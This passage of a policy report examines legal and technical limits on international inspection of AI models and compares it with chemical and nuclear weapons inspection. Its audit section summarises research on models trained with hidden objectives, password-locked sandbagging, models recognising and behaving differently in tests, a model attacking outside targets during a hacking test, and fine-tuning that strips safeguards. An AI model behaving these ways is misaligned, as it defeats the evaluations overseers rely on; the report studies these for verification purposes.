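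The answer may change if the government classes the model as a dual-use item, meaning one with both civilian and military uses. China has two lists for dual-use exports that are separate from the catalogue, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The Ministry of Commerce's *Notice on Adjusting the Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited and Restricted from Export* (2025), which last revised the catalogue, added that dual-use technologies come under export control. They are therefore subject to the Export Control Law of 2020, which applies when a controlled item crosses the border and also when a Chinese person or company provides one to a foreign person or company, wherever this happens. The *Export Control Law of the People's Republic of China (Draft for Comment)* already included the idea of controlling such transfers.

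It's unclear whether "providing" includes letting someone look. In June 2026, the ministry invited the public to report illegal exports of technology related to strategic minerals. It listed inspections and testing among the possible routes, along with exhibitions, training, joint research and consultancy, according to a summary by the law firm CMS (*China expands reporting regime for export control and adds 14 EU entities*). On this view, a visitor who learns how a rare-earth plant works during a test could receive controlled technology without taking anything away.

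The June notice does not apply to AI, and an "inspection" in a commercial contract is different from an official safety inspection, but it would be rash to assume that the Ministry of Commerce would treat AI more leniently. Its *Decision to Impose Export Controls on Rare-Earth Technologies* (2025) defined controlled technology to include design drawings, process settings and simulation data. Model weights and training settings are similar kinds of information. Beijing suspended the decision for a year in November 2025 as part of a trade truce with Washington, so it is better evidence of how Chinese officials draft such controls than of what they currently enforce.

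A developer could avoid the uncertainty by asking for approval before the inspector arrives. An agreement between governments could also state that a specified examination on Chinese soil is lawful. Without either, the company's engineers would be relying on their own reading of "provide", and a mistake could lead to prosecution.

### China's data laws

Training data can be restricted even when nobody regards the AI model as sensitive. China's Data Security Law and Personal Information Protection Law, both from 2021, restrict sending data abroad. Data classed as "important" can leave the country only after a security assessment by the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Under rules from 2024, a company also needs this assessment to export the personal information of more than a million people in a year, or sensitive personal information about more than 10,000. The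 text used to train a large model could easily exceed either threshold.

These rules apply even if the data stays on a server in China, because the regulator's guidance counts it as an export when a foreign institution or person can query, retrieve or download the data. An evaluator in Washington who searched a Chinese dataset through a secure connection would therefore be receiving an export, even if the connection blocked copying. It is less certain whether the rules cover a foreign official who searches the dataset in Beijing, because the guidance refers to both who has access and where the data goes.

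China's Data Security Law also forbids anyone in China to give data stored there to a foreign court or law-enforcement agency without Chinese approval, and the Personal Information Protection Law has a similar ban. Lawyers often read "law enforcement" to include regulators. If a foreign safety agency could issue fines or ban models, a Chinese company would probably need approval before giving it data stored in China.

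These laws can also affect access to the weights, because a model can memorise passages from its training data and repeat them when given the right prompt. The draft catalogue seems to reflect this concern, since it would control models of any size trained on core or important data. A safety inspector testing such a model for memorised material would be trying to extract the data the law protects.

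### American controls on models

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the US Commerce Department announced an export control on model weights. The control covered certain advanced closed-weight models under a new export category, 4E091, according to CCID's Chinese translation of the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The threshold was 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, the same number as in China's 2026 draft. CCID is a Chinese government think tank, and its translators hoped their work would be useful to Chinese officials. The match may still be a coincidence, since American policy had used 10<sup>26</sup> since 2023.

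The American rule would have required a licence to send such weights to most of the world, with exceptions for companies based in the United States or certain allied countries. It exempted published weights and closed models weaker than the best open-weight model, so each stronger open release would have raised the threshold for control. According to the newsletter AI Central, the Trump administration rescinded the framework in May 2025, before companies had to comply with most of it.

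General American export law still restricts what a foreign inspector may see. Under a principle called "deemed export", showing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. The regulations expressly include visual inspection when it reveals the technology. If a company lets a Chinese engineer read the training code for a controlled model in its San Francisco office, it has exported the code to China under these rules, even if the engineer leaves without a copy.

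A foreign inspector's visit can still be legal, because most technology needs no licence for most destinations. When the Trump administration withdrew the 2025 rule, it removed the category written specifically for advanced model weights. Other controls can still apply, for example if the model contains technical data about weapons or the inspector works for a military organisation. The company would have to check each inspector's citizenship, employer and planned access, and the result could differ between members of the same team.

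The June 2026 order barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's most advanced models, regardless of where the person was. While it was in force, a foreign inspector could not lawfully run even a black-box test on those models.

The American government's voluntary pre-release review, which grew out of an order in June 2026 and a framework in August, gives officials no right to demand weights or training data, so they cannot extend such a right to a foreign partner. The government could let foreign experts join a review, but only if the company agreed and export law allowed it.

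The review appears to omit open-weight models, so the American government may never have tested an American open-weight model before its release. Once the model is released, a Chinese laboratory can download it and examine its weights without anyone's permission. American officials may test closed models that foreign inspectors can't examine.

### European powers to demand access

The European Union has the most explicit power to demand access to foreign companies' models. Its AI Act applies to developers that put a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever they are based. The Act presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The hypothetical sparse model above would pass this threshold, but it is well below the 10<sup>26</sup> that China and the United States chose.

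The European Commission, the EU's executive, usually starts with documents. Under the EU AI Act, a developer must keep a technical file and hand it over on request. The file describes the model's architecture and number of parameters, its training process, the computing used, and the type and origin of the training data. It does not have to include the dataset itself. Developers of open-weight models are exempt from keeping the file unless their model poses a systemic risk.

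The Commission can evaluate a model if the documents are not enough to judge whether the developer has complied, or to investigate a systemic risk, for example after a warning from its scientific panel. Article 92 of the Act lets it request access through an API or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The article does not name weights. They would easily fit under "technical means", but a developer might contest a demand for a full copy if an examination on its own servers would be enough.

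When the Commission requests access, it must state the legal basis, the purpose and a deadline. It may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine developers that refuse access. The maximum fine is 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also order a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market.

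In return, the Act requires everyone involved to keep the information confidential. Article 78 protects trade secrets, including source code, and requires authorities to request only strictly necessary data, protect it with adequate cybersecurity, and delete it when they no longer need it. A cautious state would demand similar duties of an international inspector, though a company that suffers a leak can also take the European authorities to court.

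Article 78 also allows the Commission and EU governments to exchange confidential information with foreign regulators, provided that the two sides have an arrangement guaranteeing adequate confidentiality. In principle, European evaluators could examine a model and share their findings with a foreign regulator that never sees the weights. But the Act does not oblige the EU to share anything, and a developer would be more reluctant to cooperate if it expected the findings to be shared abroad.

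European and Chinese law could easily conflict. If the European Commission asked a Chinese developer for internal records about training data on a server in Hangzhou, the company would risk a European fine by refusing, but could break China's Data Security Law by complying without Beijing's approval. The company could ask both governments for more time, but only an agreement between them would remove the conflict.

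The EU AI Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. European governments gave themselves this exemption, and other states would want the same one from an international inspection. The Commission's powers are therefore a good model for inspecting commercial products, but they offer little guidance on how a state could check a rival's military AI.

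### Trade agreements and source code

Governments have also promised in trade agreements not to make foreign companies hand over source code. The agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada, in force since 2020, is one of the broadest. A member may not demand access to a foreign company's source code, or to an algorithm expressed in it, as a condition of letting the company sell its software. The clause was written in response to a fear that governments would demand code in the name of security and pass it to local competitors.

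The agreement makes an exception for regulators and courts, which may require a company to make code available for a specific investigation, inspection or examination but must protect it from unauthorised disclosure. The exception would clearly cover an inquiry into one model after a serious accident. A rule that every developer must submit its code before release is harder to justify as a "specific" inspection, and a company could argue that it is exactly the market condition the clause forbids.

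The Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade pact among mostly Pacific Rim countries, has a narrower ban that protects the source code of mass-market software but not of software used for critical infrastructure. A government could therefore demand the code of an AI system that runs a power grid, but demanding a consumer chatbot's code might breach the agreement.

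Neither text clearly covers model weights, which are numbers rather than source code that a programmer can read and edit as instructions. The North American agreement defines an algorithm as a defined sequence of steps for solving a problem. A developer could argue that the weights and code together meet this definition, but the simpler reading is that the clause protects the training code and the code that runs the model, not the weights or training data. No authoritative ruling has settled the point.

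These clauses restrict what one government can demand from another country's companies. They would not stop two governments from agreeing to reciprocal inspections, especially if the companies consented. They also don't apply between the United States and China, which have no trade agreement with a general ban on source-code demands. China has applied to join the Pacific agreement, but the United States withdrew from its predecessor in 2017.

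In the "Phase One" trade deal with the United States in January 2020, China promised to limit officials' requests for confidential business information to what they need for legitimate regulation. Only government staff who need the information may see it, and outside experts who compete with the company may not. American negotiators wanted to protect American companies from Chinese regulators. A Chinese negotiator could ask for the same protections for a Chinese developer facing American inspectors, and American officials would have difficulty calling them unreasonable.

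The United States used to promote trade clauses that stop governments from demanding source code, because it worried about foreign governments reading American code. In October 2023, the Biden administration withdrew its support for such a ban in talks at the World Trade Organization. It wanted to leave Congress free to regulate large technology companies, whose code American regulators might also want to read.

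### Why governments get more access at home

China distinguishes even more sharply between its own officials and foreign ones. Its 2023 rules on generative AI require companies to file with the authorities and pass a security assessment before they offer the public a service that could influence opinion. During an inspection, the company must explain the source, size and types of its training data, how people labelled the data, and how the algorithm works. It must also give inspectors technical and data support. Officials must keep trade secrets and personal information confidential.

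A 2024 Chinese technical standard shows how training data can be checked without anyone reading the whole dataset. Under the standard, companies manually examine at least 4,000 randomly selected items from their training data, and at least 96% must pass. The check looks mainly for content that is illegal or politically unacceptable in China, so the results reveal little about whether the model could help build a weapon. Random sampling would also probably miss a few hundred dangerous documents among billions. But the standard shows that Chinese regulators accept partial inspection of training data as useful evidence.

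If an American inspector asked for the same explanation and sample, Chinese data law could require the company to refuse. The Chinese government would consider this consistent, because its own officials answer to it and it must protect the data. The US government reasons similarly when it tests American models while restricting foreigners' access to them. The EU is unusual in demanding access mostly to other countries' models, since American and Chinese companies develop most of the leading ones. Its leverage comes from the size of its market, but a company can leave that market if the demands become too intrusive.

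Both China's draft and the withdrawn American rule are also more lenient about using a model than about transferring its weights, because no one can recall a copied file, while selling access through an interface brings in money and keeps the weights in the country. Foreign evaluators can therefore usually ask a model questions, subject to the company's terms, but they may need a licence, a security assessment or a special agreement to examine unpublished weights or training data.

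The American order on Anthropic's models was an exception, but the dispute over distillation could lead to more such orders. Distillers use the same interfaces as black-box evaluators. If the American government limited foreign access to stop distillers without exempting safety testing, Chinese evaluators could lose the only form of access to closed American models that they can now get without its help.

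## How much does an evaluator lose without weights or training data?

The loss depends on what the evaluator wants to establish. An evaluator who can only question a model can often show that it has a dangerous ability, but the answers are much weaker evidence that the model lacks one or has no hidden aim. Researchers have measured how much access matters by planting secrets in models and having auditors with different kinds of access look for them.

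### The argument against black-box audits

When Casper, Kolt and colleagues published *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* in 2024, outside audits of leading models relied mostly on black-box access. They objected that a model accepts far more possible inputs than anyone can try. Auditors have to guess which ones matter, so they tend to miss rare failures such as a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. A developer that knows the test questions can also change the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

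"Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits" argues that white-box access lets auditors calculate attacks instead of guessing them, study the internal activity behind an answer, and fine-tune the model to bring out dormant abilities. It also argues for "outside-the-box" access, meaning access to documents, code, training data and the developer's own test results. This information helps auditors design better tests and trace a problem to its cause.

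The point about fine-tuning has the most support from later work. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) examined methods that developers use to remove harmful abilities from a model. Fine-tuning undid the best of these methods within 16 steps, each a small adjustment of the weights. An auditor who could only ask the model questions might have concluded that the abilities were gone. Attacks that altered the model also gave conservative estimates of how well new input-based attacks would work, so they help evaluate even models whose weights attackers will never be able to change.

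The evidence on reading a model's internal activity is more mixed. The best-known experiment on training data is hard to interpret, although it seems conclusive at first.

### Finding a planted aim

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, gave four teams a model they had built with a secret aim. The aim was to exploit flaws in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. A model learns to give answers that score well, so if the reward model has a flaw, the model may learn to exploit it instead of helping the user.

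*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how the researchers planted the aim in two stages. They first trained the model on text that included documents about a fictitious Oxford study, which listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share. Some were harmless, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes, but others, such as an aversion to advising people to see a doctor, were not. They then trained the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal that it was doing so. The model also acted on some of the other five, which suggested that it had learned a general aim as well as a list of habits.

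The teams knew neither the aim nor how the researchers had trained the model. Three of them had the weights and could search the training data, and all three found the aim. The fourth team could only send the model messages and did not find it. The successful teams combined behavioural tests, searches of the training data, and sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into many simpler patterns. Ideally, each pattern corresponds to one recognisable concept.

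The same three teams had both the weights and the training data, so this result doesn't establish which of the two made the difference, though it is often taken as evidence for white-box access. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write that success at this task depended crucially on the training data. Even the sparse autoencoder seems to have depended on the data, and may have worked mainly as a way of searching it. When Anthropic researchers later replaced the human teams with AI agents, the agents succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the planted model's own data and failed with one whose training data lacked the invented documents.

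By 2026, agents could find the model's aim without its training data by using a natural language autoencoder, a tool that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced. The tool starts from two copies of the model under study. One copy turns a snapshot of internal activity into an English description, and the other tries to rebuild the activity from that description alone. Training rewards accurate rebuilding, so the description has to carry information about the activity. In a typical successful audit, an agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, applied the tool to the answer, and read descriptions of the behaviour as a known reward-model bias.

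Some of the tool's descriptions are false, and building it requires training modified copies of the inspected model, which takes about the deepest access an inspector can have. The researchers also changed the grading rules to give credit for evidence from the model's internals, so their success rates are not directly comparable with earlier ones.

The same experiment gives a reason to doubt that an inspector needs all the training data. Agents that could search only the first-stage data, which contained the invented documents, did better than agents that could search everything. The agents with full access mostly searched the later stages of training, where they expected to find the cause.

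### A larger test with 56 models

The planted aim was only one secret in one model, while *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) covers 14 hidden behaviours across 56 models. The researchers made the models from an open-weight Llama model and gave each one a single behaviour, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. Some models learned their behaviour from example conversations and others from documents describing it. The researchers then trained all of them not to confess, using a weaker or a stronger method. An AI agent investigated each model and made ten guesses at its secret, and a run counted as a success if any guess was right.

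The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs using ordinary chat. The best tool, a black-box one, raised this to 58.0%. It used a second AI model to write many varied openings, which the inspected model continued as plain text, outside the usual chat format. White-box tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by almost four percentage points on models that had gone through the stronger training against confession. One tool adjusted the model's internal activity to make it more honest, but the model then often admitted to faults it did not have, and the agent wasted time on them.

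These results are evidence against any general claim that white-box tools beat black-box ones, but they weaken the case for access less than they seem to. The investigating agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and a stronger model might make better use of internal evidence. The successful black-box tools also need more control over the input than many commercial interfaces allow, so an evaluator would still have to ask the owner for special access. With the hardest models, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

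Black-box audits work best when the model reveals what it was trained to do. *How to train your model organism* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.79, where 1 would be perfect, between how often a model talked about its planted bias and how often black-box audits found it. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested models that hid nothing. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three models that the researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of the two harmless ones. A state that wanted to deceive an inspector would train its model to conceal this kind of behavior.

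### Models that underperform on purpose

A state might also want its model to look weaker than it is. Researchers say a model is "sandbagging" when it conceals its abilities, for example by failing a test it could pass. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues from Britain's AI Security Institute, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic tested whether evaluators would notice sandbagging.

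A red team prepared five models, and a blue team had to work out which of them underperformed and on which tests. Two did, code-named Cedar and Oak. The red team had trained both to imitate a much weaker model unless the input contained a password. Using the password proved that the models still had the ability. Cedar underperformed on many kinds of test, and its password was a string of special symbols. Oak underperformed only on hacking challenges, and its password was a list of tools indented by two spaces instead of four.

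The other three models were honest, but the red team had made them look suspicious. Baobab overused double negatives, and Maple sometimes switched languages in the middle of its reasoning. Yew was a small model padded with layers that did nothing, so that its scores looked poor for its size.

In the first phase, the blue team had 160 hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine internal activity, but it could not train the models. It judged only one of the five models correctly. It suspected all three honest models and cleared Cedar, writing, "we are confident that the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". Cedar had learned to make a weaker model's mistakes, so its transcripts contained nothing odd. Changing the prompts also misled the team, because honest models' scores rose too, sometimes by more than Cedar's and sometimes in response to prompts that had nothing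 to do with the task.

The best evidence in this phase came from probes, which check a model's internal activity for a pattern linked to dishonest statements. The readings were clearly higher when Cedar took the tests, but double negatives also raised them, and the probes did not work on Oak. The team could not tell which readings to believe, so it gave them little weight, even though white-box access had pointed to the right answer on Cedar.

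In the second phase the team had 80 more hours and could fine-tune the models. It trained a model on a single correct answer from a test, then gave it the test again. Cedar's scores jumped, and the team caught it. The team also cleared Maple, but it lost confidence in its earlier, correct suspicion of Oak and finished with two right out of five. Tossing a coin for each model would average two and a half. Later analysis found that the same training would have raised Oak's score on the hacking challenges by about 35 percentage points, but the team ran out of time to try it.

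| Method | Access needed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reading transcripts | Black-box | Missed Cedar and raised false alarms about honest models |
| Trying different prompts | Black-box | Raised some suspicion of Oak, but honest models' scores rose too |
| Probes for deception | Internal activity | Pointed to Cedar but failed on Oak, with false alarms from double negatives |
| Fine-tuning on one answer from the same test | Fine-tuning | Restored the performance of Cedar and, in later analysis, Oak |
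| Fine-tuning on an answer from a different test | Fine-tuning | Useful against Cedar but not against Oak |

Fine-tuning was better at removing underperformance than at proving it. Baobab's score on a set of science questions rose by ten percentage points after fine-tuning on one example, although the model had not been doctored to underperform. An evaluator who only wants to know what a model can do can use the higher score, but that score is not enough for an inspector who has to decide whether to accuse another government of submitting a doctored model.

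Taylor and colleagues decline to estimate detection rates from the game, which had one blue team and, in its final round, only two underperforming models, both built from the same original. The game probably resembles cheating by a state more closely than it resembles a model learning to underperform by itself, because the red team directly trained the models to underperform. In one respect, the evaluators' task was easier than it would be against a state, which would not follow the game's rule against training models specifically to defeat the probes.

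Fine-tuning, the method that worked best, can be done through an interface, so the weights don't have to leave the owner. But it could reveal more of the inspecting state's secrets than ordinary testing does, because the evaluator has to supply correct answers as well as questions.

Research since the game has made probes look more useful, but doubts about them remain. In *Telling FIBS* (October 2026), probes caught sabotage better than every monitor that read only a record of the model's actions, and they cost far less to run, but false alarms remained a problem. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (November 2026) points to evidence that probes perform differently from model to model and generalise poorly from one type of deception to another. An inspector therefore could not assume that a probe developed on an American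 model would work on a Chinese one.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave well because it recognises that it is being tested. Sometimes it writes this in its visible reasoning, where an evaluator can read it. But developers have found, by inspecting models' internals, that models often recognise a test without mentioning it in their reasoning.

In April 2026, Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (the safety report published with the model) described an inspection of the model's internal activity. The company's researchers used the half of a natural language autoencoder that turns this activity into English, and left out scenarios that mentioned testing. They found signs that the model recognised a test in 7.6% of its turns, and in most of these the model did not mention this in its writing. For comparison, they found such signs in seven of about 2,700 turns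 from real coding work inside the company.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found the same pattern in Claude Opus 4.6. In seven of the 16 evaluations they examined, the tool detected awareness of the test in more than 5% of transcripts, while the model never mentioned it. Nobody can directly observe what a model believes, so the researchers checked the tool by rewriting test questions to look like ordinary requests. The tool then generally detected less awareness, as it should if it measures something real.

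Researchers can also check whether a model's awareness of being tested changes its behaviour. Anthropic suppressed the internal patterns linked to testing in an early version of Mythos Preview and ran its behavioural tests again. Misbehaviour rose moderately, mostly because the model helped more with harmful requests. Deception and power-seeking changed little, and the model still misbehaved less than two earlier Claude models.

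An experiment on OpenAI's older o3 model found a larger effect. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes how Apollo, which tests models for deception, worked with OpenAI to edit the model's written reasoning. When they removed remarks about being in a test, the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%, an increase that an evaluator who could not edit the reasoning would have missed. When they inserted such remarks elsewhere, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%.

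The distortion in current models seems smaller than that, though it may grow. Anthropic reported in its system card for Claude Sonnet 5 that the model's internal activity largely distinguishes tests from real use, but that this has had only modest effects on behaviour so far. Anthropic could determine this because it had access to the model's internals, whereas an outside evaluator without that access would have to rely on Anthropic's account.

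OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows how little an outside evaluator can sometimes conclude. Apollo had three days to test the model before its release in September, and could see its reasoning for two of them. At one high reasoning-effort setting, 41.1% of Astra's samples mentioned being in a test. Apollo found low rates of misbehaviour but did not consider them substantial evidence about the model either way, because of the model's awareness of being tested and the short time available.

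### What black-box testing does well

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every audit should include black-box testing because it produces concrete evidence about the actual system, works on any kind of model and carries less risk for the owner. Anyone with the right training can check working attack code, whereas a probe reading of the model's internals persuades only people who trust the probe.

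Britain's AI Security Institute made some of the most worrying findings about GPT-6 Astra by watching what the model did and reading its reasoning. It put Astra in simulated hacking tests where internet access seemed to have been left on by mistake. In 60 of 499 runs where the instructions did not mention the internet, the model went beyond the test and attacked outside targets, for instance by trying to insert malicious code into an open-source project. When the instructions more clearly ruled out internet access, this happened in two of 500 runs. Astra often suspected that the setting was simulated, and the institute could not tell how much this affected the results.

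Partial access can give an evaluator much of what white-box access would. Access to a version of the model without refusals is especially useful. The ordinary version of Claude Opus 5 refused to run an online influence campaign, but Anthropic also tested a version without refusals and found it well below the level needed to run one autonomously.

Visible reasoning is a less reliable substitute. Owners do not always provide it. When Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested four models for Britain's AI Security Institute, they had access to the full reasoning of the three Anthropic models but not of OpenAI's GPT-5. Models can also write misleading reasoning. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) cites an experiment in which leading models underperformed undetected 16% to 36% of the time, even with a monitor reading their reasoning.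 OpenAI found that Astra could also underperform undetected when told to, and that its reasoning revealed less about misbehaviour than its predecessor's had.

According to Charnock and colleagues, no outside evaluator had piloted white-box access on a closed model as of January 2026. The experiments in this section either used open-weight models or were run by developers on their own models. An inspector from a rival state would have less time, less help and less knowledge of the model than any of these researchers.

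### Why "cannot" is harder to show than "can"

If a model writes a working attack on a system it has never seen, that proves it has the ability. If it fails, it may lack the ability, or it may have refused, underperformed on purpose, or needed a better prompt or a tool that the evaluator did not provide.

More attempts help only up to a point. Suppose a model fails a task 300 times in a row. If its true success rate were 1%, the chance of this would be:

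0.99<sup>300</sup> ≈ 0.05

The evaluator can therefore be about 95% confident that the success rate is below 1%. That may not be reassuring, because an attacker who makes 500 attempts at a 1% success rate has a better than 99% chance of succeeding at least once. The calculation also covers only the prompts the evaluator used and the model's behavior during the test.

Deeper access helps an evaluator rule out some explanations for a model's failure other than inability. Testing a version that doesn't refuse rules out refusal, and fine-tuning removes at least some deliberate underperformance. OpenAI also counts refusals as successes to get an upper bound on what the model can do, according to a passage quoted in *GPT 6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*. This accounts for open refusals but not for a model that quietly gives wrong answers. An evaluator can honestly report at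 most that the model still failed after a stated amount of effort by skilled people.

This is awkward for diplomacy because the promises states would most like to check are mostly negative. A government would want to promise that its model cannot help build a weapon, has no hidden loyalty and was not trained on forbidden material.

The claim that safeguards hold is also a negative claim, because it means nobody can get past them. Testers with black-box access to a closed model can try what an outside attacker would try, though white-box attacks give a stricter test. Safeguards are much weaker once an attacker can alter the weights. *TamperBench* (2026) tested 21 models under those conditions, and every model's safeguards failed.

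The hardest claim to check without data is that a developer did not train on something. If an evaluator gets a model to recite a forbidden document, that is good evidence that the document was in the training data, but it may still have been there if the model recites nothing. Casper and colleagues list data evaluation among the things that even full white-box access does not allow. The evaluator needs the data itself or a trustworthy substitute, such as a proof about the training run, and some assurance that the developer has left nothing out.

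The table shows the minimum access needed to reasonably support each claim, judging by these experiments. It assumes that the tested model is the one in use.

| Claim | Least access that supports it | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The model has a dangerous ability | Black-box access, with new tasks | The model may have memorised a similar answer |
| The model lacks a dangerous ability | A version without refusals, and fine-tuning | A more skilled tester might bring the ability out |
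| The safeguards of a closed model hold | Black-box access to the complete product, with plenty of time | An attacker may find a method that nobody tried |
| The safeguards of an open-weight model hold | The weights | A new way of altering the model may remove them |
| The model has no hidden aim | White-box access and training data, which give only partial support | Current tools miss some planted aims and raise false alarms |
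| The developer did not train on forbidden data | The training data, or a proof about the training run | The developer may have left data out of what it disclosed |

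## How did weapons inspectors check things they were not allowed to see?

Weapons inspectors have long had to check things whose details are secret. A chemical plant may make a legal product using an unpublished process, and a nuclear warhead's design is secret even from most of the government that owns it. Negotiators and physicists found several ways to answer a narrow question about such things without fully revealing them. Governments have made serious use of few of these methods.

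### Managed access in chemical plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, lets any member state demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member state. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) sends the team. The inspected state has no right to refuse, and the OPCW's governing council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of the council's members vote against it within 12 hours.

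States accepted such a sweeping rule because it came with managed access, which lets the inspected state shield its secrets as long as it still answers the inspectors' question. *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, part of the treaty's verification annex, sets out the procedure and its deadlines. The accusing state names the site and explains its suspicion. The inspected state learns the location at least 12 hours before the team lands. No citizen of either country may serve on the team. If the inspected state objects to the proposed boundary, it can offer a wider one, which stands if the two sides still disagree after 72 hours at the site. Meanwhile, it must record the vehicles leaving. It must let the inspectors in no later than 108 hours after they reach the country.

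Once the inspectors are inside, they and the host negotiate access place by place. The host may clear papers from offices, cover equipment and log off computers. In exceptional cases, it may admit only one inspector to part of the site.

The host may also limit what a chemical sample reveals. Suppose an inspector wipes the inside of a reactor vessel. A full analysis would list every substance on the wipe, perhaps including a catalyst that competitors want to identify. Under managed access, the host can insist that the analysis show only whether the wipe contains chemicals on the treaty's lists or their breakdown products.

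Another option is random selection. The host asks the inspectors to choose a certain number of buildings or rooms, and they see only those. Say a site has 40 rooms, two of which hold evidence of a violation, and the inspectors may open ten. Their chance of missing both is:

30/40 × 29/39 ≈ 0.56

If two of a site's 40 rooms held evidence of a violation and inspectors opened ten at random, they would have a 44% chance of finding some. Opening 20 rooms would raise the chance to 76%. If only one room held evidence, opening ten would find it 25% of the time, so random selection works better against a large violation than a small one.

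In return for these protections, a host that withholds full access must make "every reasonable effort" to address the concern in another way. It might lift one corner of a cover to show that no pipes run into the machine underneath, or let an inspector look into a closed room from the doorway. The treaty forbids states from using secrecy to hide violations, but inspectors can't force entry. They report what they found and how much the host cooperated, and the member states decide how to interpret the report.

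The OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, a separate part of the treaty, governs what inspectors do with what they learn. They may request only the information their task requires and may not record unrelated information. Sensitive plans and photographs can stay locked up at the inspected site. Staff sign secrecy agreements that last for their employment and five years afterwards. The director-general can discipline anyone who leaks and, in serious cases, lift their legal immunity. But the organisation accepts no liability for leaks by its staff, so a company that loses a trade secret this way cannot recover the loss from the OPCW.

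Nobody knows how well these procedures would work in a real confrontation. As of July 2025, no state had ever requested a challenge inspection, according to OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). The United States has accused several members of violations, but a state that demands an inspection may have to reveal its intelligence sources and risks a retaliatory demand. If the inspectors find nothing, the accused state can also use the result as propaganda.

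States have preferred milder procedures. OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524 (dated 4 May 2026)* (2026) records that France, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom requested clarification from Russia under a treaty provision in March 2026, and that Russia replied eight days later. The OPCW has also investigated the use or threatened use of toxic chemicals in Syria, Ukraine, Britain and elsewhere under ad hoc arrangements.

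Many members have not completed their preparations for a challenge inspection. In the 2025 update, 51 of the 193 members had not designated an airport or other entry point for inspectors, and 107 had not said which radio frequencies a team could use. Deutsch (2026) reported in *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* that the organisation was also missing a quarter of its €83 million annual budget in November 2026, largely because the United States had not paid its dues.

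The United States also weakened the rule through the law that Congress passed in 1998 to carry out the treaty. The law allows the president to refuse an inspection that may threaten national security, and it forbids sending samples to laboratories abroad. The treaty contains neither exception. A government that signs an AI inspection agreement could easily add similar exceptions when it writes the agreement into domestic law.

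The better evidence for managed access comes from the OPCW's routine work. Its inspectors have visited thousands of commercial plants, and the chemical industry, which helped shape the rules, has largely accepted them. But those visits cover declared plants whose owners expect them, and a rival hiding a weapons programme would not cooperate in the same way.

### A single device that both sides must trust

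Covers and restricted samples are not enough to verify a nuclear warhead. To check that a sealed container holds a real warhead, an inspector has to measure the radiation passing through or coming out of it, and detailed measurements reveal the design. From the 1990s, engineers tried to solve this with information barriers, devices that make the secret measurement, analyse it internally and light a green lamp for a pass or a red one for a failure.

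The Trilateral Initiative, which ran from 1996 to 2002, involved the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate. Its engineers designed equipment to check plutonium from dismantled weapons. Glaser, Barak and Goldston explain in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* that this method confirmed only three attributes: that plutonium was present, that it met a minimum mass, and that its mix of isotopes was within certain limits. The initiative ended without any inspections.

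Checking only a few attributes reveals little about the warhead, but it also shows the host how to cheat. If the device passed anything with more than a hypothetical two kilograms of plutonium, a host could remove nearly half the plutonium from a four-kilogram component and still pass. The alternative is to compare each warhead with a "template", a detailed measurement of a warhead that both sides accept as genuine. This method is much harder to cheat, but the device has to handle far more sensitive data.

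Both approaches depend on a single machine that the host and the inspector must each trust. The host needs to know that it won't store or transmit the measurement. The inspector needs to know that the green lamp isn't wired to come on whatever the machine measures. Either side could settle its doubts by being the last to have the machine alone, but only one of them can be. The inspector also can't take the machine home afterwards to examine it, because it may still contain the secret measurement.

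Britain and Norway began working on this problem together in 2007. The partnership was unusual because Norway has no nuclear weapons and Britain is bound by treaty not to help any other country acquire them. The two countries designed a simple information barrier and rehearsed inspections. In a 2009 exercise they swapped roles, so that Norwegians guarded an imaginary arsenal, with a harmless radioactive source standing in for the weapon, and British specialists inspected it. The project showed that a state without nuclear weapons could contribute usefully to such work, but no inspector used the device on a real warhead under a treaty.

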